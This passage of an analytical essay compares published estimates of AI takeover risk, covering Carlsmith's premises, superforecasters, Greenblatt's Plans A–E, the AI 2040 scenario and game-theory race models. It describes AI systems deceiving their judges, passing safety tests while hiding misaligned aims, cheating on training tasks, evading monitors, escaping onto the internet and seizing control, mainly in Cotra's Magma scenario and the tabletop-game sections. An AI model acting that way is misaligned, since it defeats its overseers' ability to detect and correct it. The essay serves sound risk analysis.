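Kokotajlo and Soares expect civilisation to respond poorly. Kokotajlo thinks that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, that there are many ways suitable ones could fail to occur, and that people may not respond adequately even if they do. He puts the probability of high-impact failure at 90% and of disempowerment at 95%. If misaligned systems that are attractive to deploy are much easier to build than safe ones, these estimates together imply an 86% chance of takeover, compared with 26% under Carlsmith's estimates.

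Soares's review shows how competition can affect a premise that seems to be about engineering. He expects nobody to solve alignment between the time the first team gets a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deploys one, though he doesn't expect it to be harder than every earlier technical problem. The deployer could be a competitor, or the first team acting incompetently or reacting badly to a situation it can't win. The time available depends partly on how far behind the competitors are, and Soares thinks that making it much longer would take a worldwide effort that civilisation can't organise.

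He also doubts that a system would have to look very good before somebody deployed it, because decision-makers "will feel forced into corners". In one of his scenarios, a team knows its system is unsafe, but a state has already deployed a copy in a risky way, and the team decides that its own deployment is less risky than the state's. Two other scenarios involve no rival. In one, the employees who notice the misalignment have too little influence to stop the project. In the other, developers find their system drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans stop appearing in their tests.

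Carlsmith is more hopeful in his replies. He finds the scenario with the state easy to imagine, but thinks the heads of AI companies would react much more strongly to explicit plans for mass murder. He adds that this depends partly on the kind of race they are in. He expects years of useful research on increasingly capable systems before the most dangerous ones arrive. He also expects regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology to delay large-scale deployment, which might help even if some of the delay would be considered incompetence in another industry.

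Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about what people would do after a warning. Soares calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, but predicted that it would not lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He thinks this research has little benefit and only a few academics defending it. He expects even less restraint with AI, which has large economic benefits and enormous businesses behind it. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but points to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He can imagine research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

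Soares concedes that such a disaster might change people's minds, but thinks it very unlikely to happen. A system would have to be capable enough to kill 50 million people but not capable enough to kill everyone, and he expects AI to pass through that range quickly. If this technical objection is right, even a government willing to act on a warning shot might never receive one. Carlsmith had some sympathy with the point and was considering changing his credence for disempowerment.

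### Rivalry as a safeguard

Aschenbrenner draws almost the opposite conclusion about competition, arguing that it usually keeps people, companies and states in check even though they already have conflicting aims. He thinks society manages to direct Amazon towards broadly useful ends, for example, despite the company's power. He argues that a misaligned AI system would likewise face other AI systems, national armies and governments that could cut off its supply of computer chips, by naval blockade if necessary.

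He also thinks that societies are too cautious about new technology. Any country that deployed a Covid vaccine six months early would have gained a huge competitive advantage. He thinks trials in which researchers deliberately infected volunteers could have made this possible, yet no country ran them in 2020. The example is evidence against the assumption that competition always leads countries to abandon caution. But vaccine regulators had long-established powers over vaccine makers, and a country that waited did not risk defeat by one that went ahead.

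Carlsmith replies that a world with many rivals may be fairly safe if people can build aligned systems that are as capable as the misaligned ones. If they can't, the misaligned systems may compete only with each other, just as humans compete fiercely among themselves without giving chimpanzees any power. Carlsmith therefore doubts that rivalry can do more than delay the problem unless people also become able to align their systems without falling behind.

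Carlsmith and Soares mostly treat a larger number of developers as a source of risk, since it takes only one to deploy a dangerous system. Aschenbrenner thinks that many independent systems could help people contain a dangerous one. Both can be true at different stages, which complicates any estimate of how much an agreement between developers would reduce risk. An agreement that stopped developers from hurrying would lower the chance that one of them deploys a dangerous system without necessarily reducing the number of systems that could help contain it, whereas merging all the projects would reduce both.

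### The superforecasters

As a group, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. The figures below are medians from the final round.

| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 0.81 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% | 0.69 |
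| High-impact failure | 25% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 8.0 |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| Product | 0.21% | 5.1% | 25 |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three premises, Carlsmith's probabilities are higher by factors of 2.6, 8 and 2.4, which multiply to about 49. Since his product for the first three is half theirs, his overall estimate is about 25 times theirs.

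The superforecasters' medians for the first four premises imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI will do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to the roughly 14% implied by Carlsmith's credences. The superforecasters are therefore not assuming that developers will keep dangerous systems off the market. They differ from Carlsmith mainly in thinking that the world would almost certainly recover from the damage.

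The superforecasters and Carlsmith also differ on whether humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely an ethical question, on which he sees less reason to defer to people who are good at predicting events. Without this premise, the chance of a takeover is about 0.5% by the superforecasters' medians and about 5.4% by Carlsmith's credences, which narrows the gap between them from a factor of 25 to about 10.

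The gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters may be smaller still. When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the chance that all six premises were true, their median answer was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. On this measure, Carlsmith's estimate is only five times as high as theirs.

Part of this discrepancy could arise because multiplying the median probabilities for each premise can give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's total. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 90%, a second gives them 90% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and these medians multiply to 4%. But the three forecasters' totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%.

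On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of both. Some of their optimism about 2070 may therefore come from expecting a catastrophe to take longer rather than expecting people to prevent it.

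Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters' estimates. The written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He had also expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, because higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in it.

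### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. The superforecasters also gave a higher total when asked for it directly. Both results fit Carlsmith's own warning that a long chain of premises can make the total too low, a problem critics call the multi-stage fallacy.

Soares worries that the number of premises in Carlsmith's argument may have determined his 5% estimate more than the evidence did. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain may give each premise a credence near 50%. With n premises, the total is then near (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these figures.

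His remedy is to break survival into conditions too. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get only a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers are illustrative, but the result can depend on which outcome is broken into conditions.

Carlsmith replies that some predictions require several separate things to happen. It is right to multiply probabilities when someone predicts, for example, that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thinks at least three of his claims are separate in this way: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He also doubts that all three of Soares's conditions for survival are necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20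 years to prepare, for example.

They agree that a hidden common cause can make later premises much more likely once the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's candidates include very rapid AI progress and general civilisational incompetence, and a severe race could have the same effect. Here is an invented example. Suppose a race and an agreement are equally likely. In a race, high-impact failure has a 90% chance, and disempowerment after such a failure has a 70% chance. Under an agreement, the figures are 40% and 10%. Averaging each premise separately gives 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's credences, and a product of 26%. But the correct chance that both happen is

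0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 33.5%

Most high-impact failures happen during races, so the credence for disempowerment should be about 52% rather than 40%. Carlsmith's published credences don't show how fully he adjusted for this.

Lifland also thinks Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine a particular AI system, or set of systems, and ask whether it will disempower humanity. However, the world is safe only once no developer will deploy such a system. If twenty developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying one, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them did. A reader who thinks mainly about one developer may therefore assign the later premises too low a probability.

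Lifland compares this to a strategy board game, in which a good player looks for positions that make winning likely instead of trying not to lose. One such position would be an agreement among the main developers to slow down while they do more alignment research and use safer AI systems to watch for dangerous ones. Reasoning this way, he puts high-impact failure at 90% and disempowerment at 80%.

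Carlsmith objects that looking for good outcomes in general would raise many other questions, such as whether people will misuse aligned AI. But he agrees that the world needs to reach a state where nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity, and that his study could have emphasised this more. Lifland answers that a situation can be stable enough to avoid catastrophe without being ideal in other ways.

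### Is the dispute really about institutions?

The superforecasters' lower figures for high-impact failure and disempowerment account for a factor of 21 in the gap between their estimate and Carlsmith's, but they don't necessarily mean that the superforecasters trust governments and companies more than Carlsmith does. Both premises depend partly on how people respond, but also on how capable the systems are, how quickly they improve, and whether anyone can detect their misbehaviour. Someone could give disempowerment 5% because they expect governments to cooperate after a disaster, or because they think permanently defeating eight billion people is extremely difficult even if governments don't cooperate.

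The superforecasters' 58% for alignment difficulty also fits poorly with general trust in institutions, since strict regulators would make misaligned systems less attractive to deploy. They might still trust institutions and be much more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the engineering, but the single figure doesn't separate their views on institutions from their views on engineering.

Short summaries of objections accompany the twelve public reviews. Six of the summaries mention timelines, five mention warning shots, two mention a poor response by civilisation, and two mention the number of developers. None mentions regulation, liability or international coordination by name. The full reviews contain more politics. Soares discusses coordination at length, and Aschenbrenner suggests a moratorium on dangerous systems after a frightening failure.

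Counting the reasons reviewers give can't show how much each one affected their numbers. Carlsmith suspects that forecasters differ more in how much weight they give considerations than in which ones they know about, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighting. If so, two people could write almost the same review and still give very different credences.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked more directly for the causes of disagreement in a separate exercise. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the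 other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

The institute identified four main disagreements about the longer term:

- how long it will take AI to become far more capable than humans in all relevant areas
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI
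- how well society will respond to the danger

Only the last of these is mainly about institutions, though competition could also affect the first. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If change takes four centuries longer, even slow and divided governments have time to react.

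The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment research, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. One of the best questions for both groups was whether, by 2030, independent testers would find an AI system with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

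These results suggest that the dispute is about more than competition or coordination, but they do not show that coordination matters little. Two people can both think an international agreement would halve the risk and still give very different estimates of the total risk because they disagree about the technology.

Open Philanthropy asked for only one credence per premise in its questionnaire, rather than separate credences with and without an agreement. But in his review, Aschenbrenner suggested asking something similar, namely how much of the risk comes from alignment problems that researchers could solve with a few more decades of work, and how much comes from problems that nobody can do much about. Carlsmith agreed that this was important but said his project was only to estimate the total risk.

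## How much lower do estimators put the risk if the race is slowed?

A few people have published separate risk estimates for a race and for a slower, coordinated pace. The estimates differ a lot, falling from 75% to 7% in one case. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from slowing the race, because the safer scenarios also have more careful companies and more competent governments.

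### An argument that assumes a race

Before these estimates appeared, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made racing an explicit assumption. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that a takeover is more likely than not if three things are all true:

- companies race forward, training the most powerful models they can without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity
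- one training method, which she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, is enough to produce models that powerful
- companies make a "naive safety effort", working hard on everyday misbehaviour but taking only basic precautions against a takeover

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people using computers. Magma then trains it on a wide range of tasks, from writing software to giving business advice, and rewards it when human judges like the results. Alex becomes good at planning and comes to understand how its training works and what its judges tend to miss. Because the judges sometimes reward a convincing deception more than an honest answer, the training pushes Alex to deceive them when it can get away with it.

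Alex passes all its safety tests, and Magma releases many copies to do scientific research. People soon lose track of what the copies are doing. By then, Alex can get more reward, or more of whatever else it wants, by taking control than by continuing to please people.

The assumption about training explains Alex's abilities and its reason to deceive. The assumption that Magma is racing forward explains why it doesn't stop at a weaker model, and why it deliberately trains Alex to make creative long-term plans. The assumption that its safety effort is naive rules out measures that might expose the deception, such as inspecting Alex's internal reasoning. If Magma catches Alex trying to seize control, the company only penalises the attempt, which may teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

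Neither assumption about Magma's behaviour strictly requires a rival. A monopolist might also train the strongest model it can, and it could neglect the risk of takeover because everyday safety work may be enough to make a model sellable. But Cotra thought that if such systems were possible, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build them, and everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first. She also warned that if the race turned out to be realistic, the naive safety effort could too.

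Cotra found the assumption about training plausible, but she adopted the other two to show what would happen without special precautions, not because she believed them. Her "more likely than not" is conditional on all three, so an overall probability also depends on how likely they are. For example, a reader might give racing forward 60%, the training method 50%, and a naive safety effort 70% if companies are racing. If the training method's success is independent of the other two, all three assumptions hold 21% of the time, and this route to takeover adds more than 10 percentage points to the reader's total. A reader who expects companies to pause could accept Cotra's argument and still give a low overall estimate.

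### From 75% to 7%

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a range of scenarios instead of assuming only a race. He arranges them by how much political will there is to reduce the risk. More political will gives the people working on safety more lead time, meaning time to spend on it before somebody less careful builds an equally powerful system.

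| Plan | Who acts | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years, with heavy investment in safety |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power and little support from the institution |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost no dedicated effort |

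Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. This difference does not measure the effect of ending the race, because Plans C, D and E differ in what one company does with its time and computing power. Rivals could behave in exactly the same way under all three. Any reduction in risk between E and C comes from changing a single actor's behaviour, so it is not structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Only Plan A binds the rivals to a slower pace. Under Plan B, the US government has to secure a lead over them without their agreement.

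Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. This would make little sense unless the risk could be reduced without an international agreement. But even under Plan C, the company has only a few months to prepare for a handoff, in which it lets AI systems take over building and aligning their successors, and Greenblatt expects the result to be "janky".

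### Is the lead real?

Plan B assumes a lead that may not exist. If a Chinese developer is six months behind an American one, the American developer can't spend two years on safety and remain ahead unless the US government slows the Chinese developer down too. In a later version of Plan B, which Greenblatt helped write, the United States tries to do this by degrading China's AI capability, possibly through sabotage. That might gain time, but it could also start a conflict that makes both governments less willing to be careful.

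However, the gap between two developers may be a poor guide to how long the leader can wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's study and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks much of China's progress depends on copying American progress. If so, slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, and a six-month gap might give the leader much more than six months. He made this point in a July 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, where he also said that security at AI companies was poor enough that China was probably getting their algorithms anyway. A rival that steals the leader's latest work can catch up quickly, so a long lead depends on good security as well as political will.

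Some of the same people are pessimistic about Plan C even when the leading company is responsible. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft on what such a company should do. The draft assumes that the company is 1–12 months ahead and that its leaders will make major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but still tend to press on and will take a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. Under these assumptions, misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome", though its probability could still be below 50%.

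### Plan A in 2026

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described a version of Plan A year by year, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The two countries don't trust each other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. They jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario. Companies still compete, but they publish how they train their models, and both countries raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop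 at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment.

Under race conditions, Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not. He expects progress to be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar, and their work too complex for people to understand. Even with Plan A in place, he puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15%, according to the summary published with the 80,000 Hours interview. The writers' estimates of the chance that something like Plan A will happen range from about 5% to 20%.

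### What would the extra time buy?

Kokotajlo gives examples of how a slower pace could make alignment easier. Companies train models on large collections of programming tasks, some of which can't be solved in the intended way, so a model can earn a reward on those only by cheating. Companies look for such tasks and remove them, but he thinks a thorough clean-up isn't their highest priority while they are racing.

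Another example is the alignment tax on readable reasoning. Current models do much of their reasoning in words, which people and other AI systems can monitor. A future model might instead pass complicated internal representations from one step to the next and work, say, five times more efficiently. A company in a race would be tempted to switch. Under an agreement, every company could keep the readable design and accept the lower efficiency. Kokotajlo also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design.

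He thinks time alone isn't enough, because a deceptive system could keep developers from noticing their mistakes. He also thinks human researchers without AI help would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment. He hopes they can first build human-level AI researchers that are honest, though not reliably in every situation, and then have huge numbers of them work on the problem.

To get that far, developers would have AI systems from other companies monitor each model, and train further systems to try to evade the monitors. They would use each successful evasion to improve the monitoring. They would then study how changes in training affect the models' honesty. Kokotajlo's relatively low figure for Plan A therefore depends on a technical judgement that this will work, as well as on the two governments keeping their agreement.

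### How the deal could fail

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that a regulator approves a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the early years, when regulators have had little time to learn. Publishing the research should help, because rival companies would have a reason to point out each other's mistakes. Competition would then support safety, much as Aschenbrenner expects, but only because the agreement had made the research public and given regulators time to act on what rivals told them.

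The next most worrying possibility is that the deal breaks down, for example during a war over Taiwan. The two countries would then race again, with many more chips than before. To guard against this, the plan would let each country destroy the computing power built since the deal. But by then a large part of the economy may depend on it, and a government might hesitate to destroy it over a threat that is probably harmless. In the interview, Kokotajlo accepted that this could happen, but he thought several years of alignment research would still leave the world better off than if there had never been a deal.

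The risk that an agreement breaks down also limits how long a delay can usefully be. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips might be able to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a dangerous project train its system without a large data centre that inspectors could find.

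Kokotajlo's 15% estimate depends heavily on the deal lasting. If the deal had a 25% chance of collapsing, and a collapse brought a 55% chance of catastrophe, collapses alone would contribute 13.75 percentage points. To keep the total at 15%, the risk if the deal holds would have to be under 2%, which is hard to reconcile with his view that a regulator's mistake is the most likely way for the plan to fail. Anyone who accepts his 15% must therefore think that a collapse is less than 25% likely, or that a race after several years of cooperation would be much less dangerous than a race today.

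### Trying it out in games

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems over roughly a year of imagined events. Most start a few months before companies automate AI research. In about ten, the United States and China have already agreed informally to try something like Plan A.

In the games without a deal, the players usually gave AI systems so much control that misaligned ones could easily have taken over. In one game, AI systems at several companies recommended a pause because they doubted they could align their successors, but the people playing the chief executives told them to go faster. The person playing the AI systems decided whether they were aligned, which largely determined whether there was a takeover. The games are therefore no evidence about how hard alignment is, though they are some evidence about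 how informed people expect governments and companies to behave when they are afraid of losing.

The Plan A games went much better on average, but some ended badly. Kokotajlo recalled about two in which governments restricted computing power but did not require companies to publish their research. In those games, alignment research made little progress, a new US administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned systems took over. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

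Ten games are very few, and the project designed them around its own view of how AI will develop. But the failures suggest that the details of an agreement matter. Greenblatt, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks a lower-quality version of Plan A could still help a good deal if it kept the verification and very strong transparency. In the games that ended in takeover, the players had left out the transparency.

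### Averaging over a race and a deal

The weighted average used earlier for the chance of deployment also works for the whole risk of takeover. If *d* is the probability of a deal, then

P(takeover) = *d* × P(takeover | deal) + (1 − *d*) × P(takeover | race)

Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" isn't an exact figure, so take 55% as an illustration of the risk in a race, and 15% as the risk with a deal. If a deal has a 5% chance, the total is

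0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 55% = 53%

If it has a 20% chance, the total is

0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 55% = 47%

| Chance of a deal | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 23% |

In this example, a deal cuts the risk by 40 percentage points, but raising the chance of a deal from 5% to 20% lowers the total risk by only six points because a deal remains unlikely. Someone who publishes an estimate of 53% is mostly describing what they expect to happen in a race.

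The effect also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the risk in a race were 80% rather than 55%, raising the chance of a deal from 5% to 20% would lower the total from about 77% to 67%. People who think both risks are small would expect a much smaller reduction. The superforecasters' direct estimate for Carlsmith's argument was 1%, so even an agreement that removed the risk could lower their figure by only one percentage point. Some critics of Plan A doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, or that it would be as powerful as the plan's supporters believe. They can think a slowdown isn't worth its drawbacks without being more optimistic about how companies behave in a race.

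Real outcomes are also more varied than a race or a deal. Governments might regulate their own companies, sabotage each other's, or make an agreement that lasts only two years. The same formula works with more scenarios, as long as they don't overlap and their probabilities add up to 100%.

### Would causing a deal have the same effect?

An estimate of the risk given a deal applies to worlds in which a deal happens, and these probably differ from other worlds in more than the pace of AI development. Governments that can negotiate and enforce an agreement with a rival are probably also better at regulating companies and responding to warnings. Greenblatt deliberately combines these differences in his plans, with political will, time and investment in safety all increasing from Plan E to Plan A.

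In an invented example, 20% of possible worlds have competent governments. In those worlds, the risk of takeover is 40% without a deal and 10% with one. In the other 80%, the risk is 60% without a deal and 35% with one. Competent governments make a deal half the time, and the others make one 5% of the time.

Most of the deals then happen in the safer worlds. The average risk is about 17% in worlds with a deal and 58% in worlds without one, a difference of about 40 percentage points. But it would be 56% if no world had a deal and 30% if every world had one, a difference of only 26 points. So more than a third of the apparent benefit comes from the competence of the governments that make deals.

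The bias could also run the other way, if governments tended to agree only after something had gone badly wrong. In about four of the project's games, the players shut down most AI development because a rogue AI system had escaped and was moving between computers on the internet. The risk would be higher after such an agreement than after the same agreement made earlier, so the conditional estimate could understate how much an early deal would lower the risk.

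Estimates that vary only the amount of time would help, and a commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gave an informal one. The commenter thought takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI systems before these became clearly superintelligent. A reply asked whether improving the odds in such a world was more valuable than trying to bring about a pause. Those three years might come from an agreement, but they might also come from slow technical progress, in which case the risk would fall without any change in how rivals behave.

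### Few estimators and different outcomes

Greenblatt's 7% and Kokotajlo's 15% are both for something called Plan A, but the 7% is the risk of AI takeover and the 15% is the risk of total catastrophe. Total catastrophe is broader and could include outcomes such as a world war or a permanent dictatorship, both of which worry Kokotajlo. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show that he is more pessimistic than Greenblatt about alignment, or that the plan became worse between 2025 and 2026.

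The two figures are not independent either. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote *AI 2040* with three other people. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already given estimates well above Carlsmith's when they reviewed his study. All three think very capable AI could arrive soon, so their agreement about the value of slowing down is weaker evidence than agreement among people who started from different views.

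They have also published much of their reasoning, so others can see where they disagree with it. Critics can raise the estimated risk under a deal if they think regulators would make more mistakes, or lower the estimated risk in a race if they expect companies to solve alignment quickly. Either change would make a deal look less valuable.

### Slowing down or not building it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. On this view, it matters little whether the builder is in a race, and coordination helps mainly by preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

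Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 95% chance of causing a takeover whether companies build it in a hurry in 2030 or under regulation in 2040. A deal that only delays superintelligence would leave the eventual risk at 95%, but one with a 60% chance of permanently preventing its development would lower the risk to 0.4 × 95%, or 38%.

Soares nevertheless called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, according to Mowshowitz. He doubts that it would work as written. He thinks people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably reach wrong answers, and that people would be unlikely to listen if the honest answer was to stop. But the plan might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to shut down the development of more powerful AI altogether, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Soares thinks that has a chance of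 working.

Kokotajlo says people at the institute expect Plan A to fail early, when human decision-makers approve systems that look aligned but aren't. He also thinks this mistake is the most likely way for the plan to fail, so they disagree mainly about how probable it is. He thinks researchers would probably get past this stage if they had enough time and governments carried out the plan very well.

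His main objection to Plan S is that a shutdown probably wouldn't last. Once it collapsed, companies would go back to full speed. A secret project could also catch up while everyone else was paused, whereas under Plan A the public projects could keep advancing fast enough to stay ahead of it. He might change his mind if convinced that governments could keep such an agreement for decades. In a discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

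One critic in that discussion put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if AI research continues in roughly its present form. The critic thought that regulating the research without stopping it would not lower the risk much, because somebody might discover an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic therefore wanted governments to restrict the sharing of research, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish it. Kokotajlo's side replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system was safe.

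## When does competition make it rational to deploy an unsafe system?

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both assume that rivals push each other into taking risks. This assumption doesn't explain why a developer would release a system that it knows might ruin everyone, including itself. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation. In most of its models, researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone in an equilibrium may still be worse off than if they had all acted differently.

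### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set out a short model that later work still builds on. It uses these symbols:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ
- µ is the highest possible capability, and shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners
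- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1

Safety precautions slow a team down, so a team with capability *c* and safety level *s* scores *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

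Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.6. If A takes full precautions, its score is −0.2. B can beat that score with a safety level just under 0.7, which gives B an expected payoff of almost 0.7. Letting A win would give B only 0.4, so B takes less than full precautions.

A therefore has to lower its own safety, and it can stop at 0.5, where its score is 0.3. To win now, B would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2. If B lets A win, it gets 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.2. B has no reason to undercut, so A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. Both teams would have done better if A had won with full precautions, since A would have got 1 instead of 0.5, and B 0.4 instead of 0.2.

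When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. If B's capability were 0.7, A's lead would shrink to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 83%. If instead enmity were 0.3, A could take full precautions and still win.

### What rivals know, and how many there are

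Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three levels of knowledge. The percentages below follow from their formulas with µ set to 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster: 2 teams, *e* = 0.6 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.3 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | µ/(*en*) | 17% | 0% | 67% |
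| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 58% | 49% | 75% |
| Everybody's capability | Δ/*e* | 48% | 27% | 72% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

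In Armstrong's model, teams are safest when they don't know whether the race is close, because they then have less reason to cut corners. But these teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Each firm can hold back for as long as it sees its rival holding back, and threaten to race if the rival speeds up. If new AI models stay hidden inside a company for longer before deployment, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This two-firm model is closer than Armstrong's to the situation under a treaty, and it supports Plan A's emphasis on transparency.

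In two other recent models, too, a more crowded race tends to be riskier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all the firms keep racing even though each expects to lose on balance from reaching AGI.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs racing, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so the model is not independent evidence for that figure. Its results are how the risk changes when conditions of the race change, such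 as the number of labs.

### When safer technology raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes conditions in which safety research makes a race more dangerous. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. At each step, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

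In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys it early on. The leader waits, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy the powerful version at every stage. Safety research that lowered the chance of disaster per deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the total risk, because it would make deploying the powerful version worthwhile for both states. Research that made the technology much safer still would bring the total risk back down.

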